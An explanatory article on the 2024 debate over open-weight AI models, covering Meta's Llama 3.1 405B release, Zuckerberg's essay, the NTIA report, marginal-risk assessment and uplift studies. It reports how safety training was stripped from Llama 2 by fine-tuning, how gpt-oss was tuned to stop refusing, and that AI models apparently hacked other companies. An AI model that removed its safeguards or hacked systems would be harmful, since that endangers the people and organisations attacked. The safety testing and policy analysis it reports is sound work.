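# The 2024 debate over open-weight AI models: Llama 3.1 405B and the NTIA report

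## Open weights and how the question reached the US government

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it, whereas outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's product or programming interface. From 2023, researchers, companies and governments disagreed over whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their most capable models, and the disagreement peaked in the summer of 2024. On 23 July Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open AI is safer than closed AI. A week later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department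 of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which advised the government to monitor such releases rather than restrict them.

### What a download gives

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through many calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. In training, a computer processes a large amount of text and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Training accounts for much of the cost of developing a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A person who downloads the finished weights gets the trained model without paying to develop it.

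A customer of a closed model sends a request to the developer's servers and gets a reply. The developer can log the request, refuse it, change the model or close the account. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machine or a rented one, study its internal workings, compress it, merge it with other models and pass copies on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, on their own terms. The table lists the main levels of access, with examples from the same 2026 report.

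| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted product | Use the model inside one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, through the developer | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |
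| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also see how the developer built the model | BigScience's BLOOM |

Many people call every downloadable model "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. In ordinary software, the source code is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can rebuild the program or repair a line, but a model has no exact counterpart. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, asked whether the training data or the weights should count as the source code. They also pointed out that a developer who finds a fraudulent item in the training data cannot easily remove it from the model without retraining.

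The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has since defined open-source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but may withhold data that it cannot share. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that this definition makes no sense because a neural network's training data is its source code, and the definition lets developers withhold some of it.

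Meta calls its Llama models open source, but they fall short of both standards because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and does not publish the training code. The label was in dispute throughout 2024. The term "open-weight" avoids that dispute and names the component that matters most for misuse, since anyone with the weights can run and alter a model whatever the licence allows. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

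### The five properties of open models

On 27 February 2024, during the policy debate, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks.) The paper lists five properties that set open-weight models apart, each of which is a source of both benefit and risk.

Open weights most obviously broaden access to a model. A developer can ask people to register or accept conditions before they download, but such conditions are so hard to enforce that the weights become, in effect, public. Academics, auditors and journalists can then examine the model directly, small firms can build products on it, and fraudsters can use it too. The remaining barriers are skill and the cost of hardware.

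Open models are more customisable, which changes who decides what they will do. The developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, while people who hold a model's weights can set other limits, or fine-tune it for a language the developer neglected, as one group did for Thai. This freedom also allows harmful uses, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, the training and filters that developers add so that it refuses harmful requests. Safeguards on closed models can also be removed, but their developers have more ways to prevent it.

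Local use matters most where data is sensitive. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines and adapt it to its own records without sending those records to an AI company. Local use also means that no supplier can cut off service to a criminal who runs a model at home.

A developer also cannot recall open weights once it has released them. It can stop distributing them and ask websites to take them down, but it cannot reach the copies people have already made. The NTIA noted that the French company Mistral published one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. If someone later finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Permanence is an advantage for science, because companies regularly retire closed models, and researchers who relied on one can then no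 longer repeat their experiments.

Weak monitoring, the last of the five, means that the developer cannot see or block what people ask of the model, so misuse can go unnoticed. The developer also loses the usage records that companies with closed models rely on to improve their products. Yet some legitimate research needs an unmoderated model. Kapoor and colleagues cited work that simulates human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would suppress. Some monitoring may still be possible when people run open models on commercial hosting services, as many do, because the host knows which model its customers are using and could cooperate with the developer.

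Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged limits to the benefits. Researchers cannot trace a bias back to the data that caused it from the weights alone, and free models do not reduce the power of the few companies that supply computing hardware. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That is a reason for some caution about how they weighed the two sides, but less so about the list itself, since later work with a stronger focus on danger describes much the same trade-off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), for example, weighs more open research and testing against a greater potential for misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that some models might enable acute misuse if developers release the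 weights, while others might hold back science or concentrate power if developers keep them closed.

### Marginal risk

If every property on the list brings both benefits and risks, the list is not enough to judge whether a given release is wise. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed assessing a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, and set out a six-step procedure for doing so.

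Burglars use crowbars, but a new hardware shop that sells them adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary if four others on the street already do. The added risk would be large if the new shop sold a key that opened every front door in town. The added risk of an open-weight model is likewise measured against a baseline, which consists of closed models, open models already in circulation, and other tools such as web search.

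Assessments of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. The same model can look harmless compared with last month's releases but worrying compared with a world that has only web search. Over time, a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the one before, can also add up to a large increase in risk that no single comparison reveals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this problem. The NTIA, which adopted marginal risk as its test, said that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

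### From LLaMA to the White House

Developers had worried about publishing weights before Meta did so. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language models in stages, from the smallest in February to the largest in November, because it feared mass disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse during the release. After Stability AI openly released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, however, users bypassed its filters and AI-generated pornography spread quickly, including images that resembled real people who had not consented.

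Meta's first LLaMA models brought the issue to highly capable language models. Meta offered them on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (a model's weights are parameters, and their number roughly measures its size). The largest had far fewer parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, yet LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in one set of tests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta did not intend a public release. Researchers had to apply and accept a noncommercial licence, and Meta said it would approve them case by case, CyberScoop reported.

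The arrangement lasted a week before someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests, but by then the files were easy to find through BitTorrent. The leak was an early example of how a developer cannot take weights back once they have spread. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg with concerns about Meta's release strategy.

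Meta responded by releasing Llama 2 in July 2023, this time letting businesses as well as researchers download the weights once they accepted the licence. Training the Llama 2 family had taken 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which Kapoor and colleagues priced at about $6 million at February 2024 cloud rates. Few university groups could have paid that, but they could now download the trained weights instead.

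Three months later the question reached the president. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a wide-ranging directive on AI. One of its central terms was "dual-use foundation model". To count as one, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that the model learns from raw material without human labels;
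- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- people can apply it across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to support powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

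Two parts of the definition bear directly on open weights. It covered models that someone could easily modify into dangerous ones, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards. But it also excluded models below a minimum size, which the NTIA interpreted as 10 billion parameters. That would have excluded the smallest LLaMA whatever its abilities, though the agency acknowledged that newer small models can match older large ones.

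The definition also covered closed models, and the order's main duties suited them better. Companies developing models covered by the definition had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety tests, and how they protected the weights from theft. This last requirement made little sense for a company that intended to publish its weights. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

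Section 4.6 dealt with that case, and it imposed no rule. Its drafters acknowledged substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president with recommendations. The task fell to the NTIA. (The order itself did not last: Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and an order of June 2026 provided only for voluntary testing before release, as described in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).)

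The NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024 and gave the public until 27 March to answer. The agency began by acknowledging that "openness" and "wide availability" had no agreed meaning, and it asked whether weights should count as widely available once 10,000 organisations hold them, or a million. It posed nine main questions, most with several parts. It asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and of other software, whether anyone could regain control of weights after release, and whether the 10²⁶ threshold would remain useful. It also asked how long open models take to match a new closed one. This delay, now often called the capability lag, would help a government judge how much warning it has.

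The NTIA based its report largely on the 332 comments it received and the two public events it held. The 270 days ended on 26 July 2024, three days after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

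## Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B and Zuckerberg's essay

On 23 July 2024, Meta released three Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg called the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, the first open model at the level of the industry's best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, made a slightly weaker claim, that the 405B was on a par with leading systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and close to the state of the art.

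### The model and its results

The model has 405 billion parameters. Its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, holds up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A token is a word or part of a word. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, of which about half covered general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% languages other than English. Meta published both the base model, which continues a text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

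The table gives some of the scores in Meta's paper, in per cent.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, without worked examples (general knowledge) | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
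| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 91.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 91.6 |

Of the 16 results Meta listed, the 405B beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 14, tied on one and lost on one. It won nine and lost seven against GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. It won eight of 15, with one tie, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had launched in June. Meta compiled the comparison itself and many of the margins are under a point, so the counts are weak evidence of which model was better, but they do support the claim that an open-weight model had reached the same class as the closed ones. The 405B's clearest weakness was in graduate-level science, where it trailed Claude by eight points.

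### What it took to train and run

Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For the 405B, that gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹ parameters) × (15.6 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The result matches the figure in Meta's paper, which is almost 50 times the computation behind the largest Llama 2.

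Lawmakers had begun to use training computation as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, but they set different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force nine days after the release, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B had used nearly four times that amount. The act exempts free and open models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*. In the United States, Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much computation to reach. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the same number and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

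The model's memory requirements limited who could run it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes (GB). A standard AI server of the time had eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all, so Meta split the model across 16 chips in two machines. Meta also published a way to store most of the parameters in one byte each, which allowed the model to run on a single server with little loss of quality. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would need about 200 GB, far more than a home computer's graphics card could hold.

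Anyone could download the 405B model, but few people could run it at home. Companies, governments and well-equipped universities had suitable machines. Most other users had to rent chips, use a hosting company or run the smaller models instead. The hardware requirements limited casual misuse in 2024, though a criminal group with a modest budget could rent the chips it needed.

### The licence

The Llama 3.1 Community License allowed people to use, change and redistribute the model free of charge, including for business. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Developers who distributed a product built on the model had to display the words "Built with Llama", and any new model they made from it needed a name beginning with "Llama". A separate policy prohibited uses including military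 work, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta relaxed one earlier rule by allowing developers to use the model's outputs to improve other models.

Critics denied that Llama was open source because of these conditions. The standard definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against any group of users or any field of activity, so a cap on large companies and a list of banned uses both violate it. The Open Source Initiative had already rejected the label for Llama 2 in July 2023 because Meta restricted how people could use it, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI*. Llama 3.1 kept both kinds of restriction, so the objection still applied. Meta's terms could keep a rival technology giant from building on Llama, but they could do little to stop an anonymous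 fraudster or a foreign army from doing so.

### The essay's case for openness

Zuckerberg's essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), opened with the history of Unix, an operating system that large technology companies developed in competing closed versions. Linux, a free alternative, first attracted developers because it was cheap and they could change it. In time it became more advanced and secure than its closed rivals, and it now runs most cloud computers and phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way.

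The analogy with Linux is weakest on how the product improves. Thousands of programmers send changes to Linux, and its maintainers merge the good ones into the next version. People who fine-tune Llama produce separate models that Meta can't simply merge into the next Llama, which it has to train at great expense. Outsiders also contributed tools and ways to run the model more cheaply. Still, Linux users can expect the project to survive if any one company leaves, whereas the next Llama depended on a decision by Meta.

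Zuckerberg next argued that developers gain control and privacy by running the model locally, and need not depend on a supplier that can change its prices or rules. He said that running the 405B cost about half as much as running GPT-4o. Much of this holds up, and even prominent critics of open release accept the economic case. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The independence Zuckerberg promised was limited, however, because developers could keep the 405B forever but would still need someone to supply its successor.

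In the essay, Zuckerberg was frank about what Meta stood to gain. He complained that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he wanted to avoid the same dependence in AI. If Llama became a standard, other companies would improve the tools and chips around it, and Meta would benefit. Giving the model away cost Meta little because the company did not make its money by selling access to AI models.

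That explains why Meta could release its models openly, but it gives little assurance that Meta would keep doing so, since a company's interests can change. By August 2026 Meta had begun selling access to its newest model, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, supports open-source AI but warned that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

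Much of the 2024 controversy concerned safety. Time reported that many AI safety researchers blamed open models for harms such as deepfakes and feared worse from more powerful ones. Zuckerberg divided the dangers into unintentional harm, such as a model giving bad medical advice or pursuing a goal in a way its makers never wanted, and intentional harm, where someone deliberately misuses a model.

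Zuckerberg argued that open models should pose less risk of unintentional harm because many people can examine them, just as outside scrutiny has made open-source software more secure. Access to weights allows research that a closed model's interface does not. But weights are billions of numbers, which people cannot read the way they read a program's source code. Correcting a fault may also require retraining, and copies of the old version stay in use.

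Amodei disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, raised a more basic objection in August 2026. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and Aguirre asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. If nobody can control such a system, letting more people inspect it provides only limited reassurance. The objection also applies to closed models, so it is at least as much a reason not to build the system as a reason not to publish it.

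### Does shared AI favour defenders?

Zuckerberg proposed judging the risk of intentional harm against what people can already do with web search, but he also considered that a lone attacker might someday use AI to create entirely new dangers. He looked to a balance of power for protection, arguing that if everyone has models of a similar generation, the side with more computing power should have the advantage, and that governments and large institutions have far more of it than criminals do. As an example, he cited Meta's social networks, where the company's large AI systems catch attackers who use smaller ones.

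The argument holds only if extra computing power improves protection, which depends on the kind of attack. It is fairly strong for cybersecurity, where a defender can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own code, and more computing power allows a more thorough search. Lane similarly said in 2026 that shared access to open systems helps protect targets such as voting systems and benefits infrastructure. The defender still has to install the repair in time, which many organisations fail to do.

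Biology may be different. Amodei worried that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. A government with a thousand times an attacker's computing power might design a vaccine very quickly, but it would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread.

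The comparison to social networks leaves out this difference. Meta can inspect and delete any Facebook post because every post passes through its servers, but no institution can monitor the world's laboratories in the same way.

The argument's premise also does not fully support its conclusion. Large institutions could defend themselves with closed models, under contract with the developers, and criminals would lack equal access. Publishing the weights mainly helps defenders without such contracts, such as a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software. This benefit is real, but it differs from large actors checking small ones, and it has to outweigh what attackers gain from the same download.

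Neither side had measurements that settled the question. Amodei presented the biological asymmetry as a worry and wanted to decide the question by testing models before release rather than by assumption. Amodei and Zuckerberg also had business reasons for their views, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Meta in 2024 did not. On the arguments alone, Zuckerberg's claim is plausible for some cyberattacks but weak for pandemics, so it cannot support a general rule that sharing is safer.

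### China and stolen weights

The essay's last major argument concerned states with large resources, above all China. Zuckerberg thought closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies are skilled, most technology companies have poor security and a model fits on a thumb drive. (The 405B's 810 GB would fit on a one-terabyte drive.) He therefore thought a world of closed models would give a few large companies and America's adversaries access to the leading systems, but not universities and start-ups.

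However, theft differs from publication. A spy agency has to break in, may fail, and has reason to keep what it steals to itself, whereas publication gives the model to every government and armed group at once, for free. Companies can also improve poor security.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, had adapted an earlier Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process military intelligence. Meta replied that its terms forbade such use and that one outdated model hardly mattered compared with China's own investment in AI. A few days later, the company opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, although its standard policy banned military use.

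The case confirms that Meta could not enforce its licence abroad. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the model was small and old and nobody showed that ChatBIT gave the Chinese army an ability it would otherwise have lacked. It also does not test Zuckerberg's claim about theft, because the model was freely available.

Two years later, the flow had partly reversed. The Oman Observer reported that American companies were using inexpensive Chinese open models to reduce their AI bills, and that US officials were considering a ban. Zuckerberg opposed one, telling the Financial Times it was "not an effective solution", according to The Next Web (2026). Amodei did not want a ban either, and argued that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret and given only to the army. If a hostile state can build strong models itself, whether American companies release their models openly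 matters less than it seemed to in 2024.

### Meta's course after the essay

Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. Meta released two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 and postponed a much larger one called Behemoth. Both released models use a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by sending each token through only a fraction of the parameters. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Applied to the active parameters only, the formula above gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ training operations, or 6% of the figure for the 405B. This estimate excludes any computation for larger models that helped train Maverick.

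Llama 4 did not become the leading model. Griffin and Wagner (2026) wrote in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that the Llama family "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley". Meta hired a new research team under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, and began work on a closed model.

Zuckerberg's language also changed. In a July 2025 post on "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, compared this with Zuckerberg's confident essay of the year before. Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a large enough jump in ability might make open release unsafe, so the shift was less abrupt than it looked. Still, the essay's broad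 case for openness had given readers little reason to expect a retreat within a year.

Meta released Muse Spark, the model from Wang's team, as a closed model. It trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on public rankings of coding, reasoning and writing, and Meta marketed it as a cheaper alternative. Contrary to the 2024 forecast, Meta's best model was neither open nor the industry's most advanced. Open models did keep closing the gap with the best closed models, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot led this progress.

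Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026. In a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called a "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejected the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. The essay extends his 2024 reasoning, with more emphasis on the danger that a few institutions will control AI. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), that centralisation was a greater risk than any of the specific risks others discuss. In the essay, he also gave Meta's independent board the power to approve safety criteria for releases, a check absent from the 2024 essay.

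The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight line that can run on a laptop. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, which means it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without Llama's limits on large companies or particular uses. Meta also promised to publish, within weeks, the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which was its most advanced model on the market at the time, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026).

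Meta kept the promise on 15 October, a little over two months later, by releasing the weights under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's engineers confirmed in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that this version had extra safety training because people would run it without the filters used in Meta's own service. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta again used its own licence, which its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as having "limited commercial terms".

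Hardware had also become less of a barrier than it was in 2024. Muse Spark Open has twice as many parameters as the 405B, yet it runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 816 GB of the combined 1,024 GB, and each token requires about a tenth as much arithmetic as it did with the 405B.

Three days before the weights appeared, Meta launched a more capable model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Wang said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing both safety and capabilities. Constantin noted that only five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rival laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them.

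Wang's rule is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 essay. His argument about defenders depended on everyone having models of a similar generation, but Meta now planned to keep its strongest generation to itself. The new policy allows for a possibility Zuckerberg had played down in the essay, that some models may be too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

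## What the release added to existing risk: tests and arguments

Zuckerberg's claim that open models favour defenders was based on reasoning rather than measurements, as were most of the replies. But by July 2024 Meta had also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B helped people plan and carry out attacks, and in February Kapoor and colleagues had set out what such tests would need to show.

### Six steps and two worked cases

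Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step procedure from computer security, where analysts start by specifying who might attack and how. They tried it on two kinds of misuse, as the table shows.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed teams find flaws automatically | Individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances or public figures |
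| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People have long used Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Users have tuned open models to depict specific people, with documented harm |
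| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Platforms can remove specially tuned models and images, but the original models stay in circulation |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them | Misuse continues on private platforms, however safe future models are |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images. A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, but the victim of a fake image has no similar way to prevent harm. The low rating applies only to finding flaws. They said that other threats, such as malware, need separate assessments, and complained that people often lump them all together as "cybersecurity".

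Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. For example, a study might describe a danger in detail without assessing how much of it existed before open models. The incomplete studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, though the researchers cautioned that this did not make the studies wrong.

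That caution is easy to lose in a policy debate, where "nobody has shown added risk" can soon turn into "there is no added risk". The framework's designers also acknowledged that it does not weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### The case for restraint

In a 2023 paper, one of the seven studies, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued for restraint with highly capable models. Developers cannot take back released weights, so the potential harm from a mistaken release grows as models become more capable. Holding back a model that turns out to be harmless deprives the public of some months of benefit, while releasing one that turns out to be dangerous may cause harm for years.

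This reasoning is a serious answer to the demand for evidence because it does not depend on proof that a particular model is dangerous. It is strongest for a model far ahead of anything else people can download, and weaker for one that others will soon match. The old weights then add little risk, although users may still find ways to get more out of them. The reasoning also does not establish when to stop waiting, since someone can always think of an untested misuse. A developer who accepts it therefore still needs tests to decide when a release is safe enough.

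### Meta's tests

An uplift study measures whether people do a harmful task better with a model than without it. Meta ran two before the release. Its *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) reported no "meaningful uplift" from the 405B in either.

In the first study, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), 62 Meta employees attempted two challenges on a hacking simulation service. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge using only the internet, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of an attack each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining greater control of it.

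With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases on average and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone could plausibly explain it. No novice finished all the phases of either challenge.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a second study, on chemical and biological weapons, in which two-person teams spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some scientific or operational experience. Some used only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 models equipped with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher, whether the researchers pooled the results or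 separated them by model or type of weapon.

Meta also tested Llama 3 models acting alone in a simulated ransomware attack, in which they issued commands to break into another computer with known weaknesses. The models were good at surveying the network, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Meta's two papers give different numbers of runs, 43 and 85, but report the same outcome. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their setup was simple and that a skilled attacker might get further by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools.

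The uplift studies compared Llama with the internet alone, but a phishing test compared it with other AI models, which bears more directly on what the release added. In simulated conversations, a model tried to trick another model, playing the target, into a mistake such as installing malware. On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, human graders gave the 405B an average of 2.62 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. An automated judge also rated Qwen 2 72B, an open model that was already available, as significantly more successful than the 405B. The comparison suggests that Llama gave phishers little they did not already have, though real people may react differently from simulated ones.

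### What a null result can show

A study that finds no significant uplift may still have missed a real one, especially if it is small. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the two stages of the hacking study had involved separate groups of 31 people and that about half of each group succeeded. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups' success rates would vary by chance, would be:

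√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/31 + 1/31)) ≈ 0.127

By the usual standard, a difference here is significant if it is at least about 25 percentage points, which is 1.96 times the standard error. A rise in success from 40% to 60% would therefore count as no significant uplift. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the effect were about 35 points or more. The same chance of detecting a 10-point effect would require about 390 people in each group.

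In Meta's actual study, the same people took part in both stages, and the researchers counted phases as well as successes. Comparing people with themselves can make a study more sensitive, but Wan and colleagues acknowledged that success varied so much between people that they could detect only large effects.

Everyone used Llama in the second stage, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice. Other influences could have hidden a benefit, because scheduled meetings left some volunteers with less time in that stage and some did not want to interrupt Llama's long answers. If half the volunteers had used Llama first, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of the order.

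The weapons study is harder to assess. Meta says it ran a preliminary study to check that the sample would be large enough, but its paper doesn't give the number of teams or the difference between their scores, so readers can't tell how large an uplift the study could have missed.

Other research from the time had similar results. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed earlier biology studies, including one with 45 participants and one by OpenAI with 100. None of the studies that compared a model against internet access found a significant uplift. Together with Meta's results, these findings suggest that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to give most attackers a very large advantage in planning. They don't rule out a modest advantage, which could still matter for an attack that might kill thousands of people.

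### Testing a model without its safeguards

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted licensing for the most advanced models, published *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) three days after the release. It objected that "as far as we can tell" Meta had tested only the version with safeguards. An attacker would not have to use that version, since researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200.

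The objection is partly right. For the phishing test, Meta used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It left out its separate filtering software in the hacking study, but did not specify in its accounts of that study or the weapons study whether the model still had its safety training. Nor did Meta report trying to make Llama better at biology or hacking through further training, as a determined attacker might.

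Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (large language models), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called it a "key flaw" to test only the released version of a model, and cited Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

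The tuned version of gpt-oss almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it matched o3 on average. The extra training barely improved its hacking ability, and no version matched o3 at hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training.

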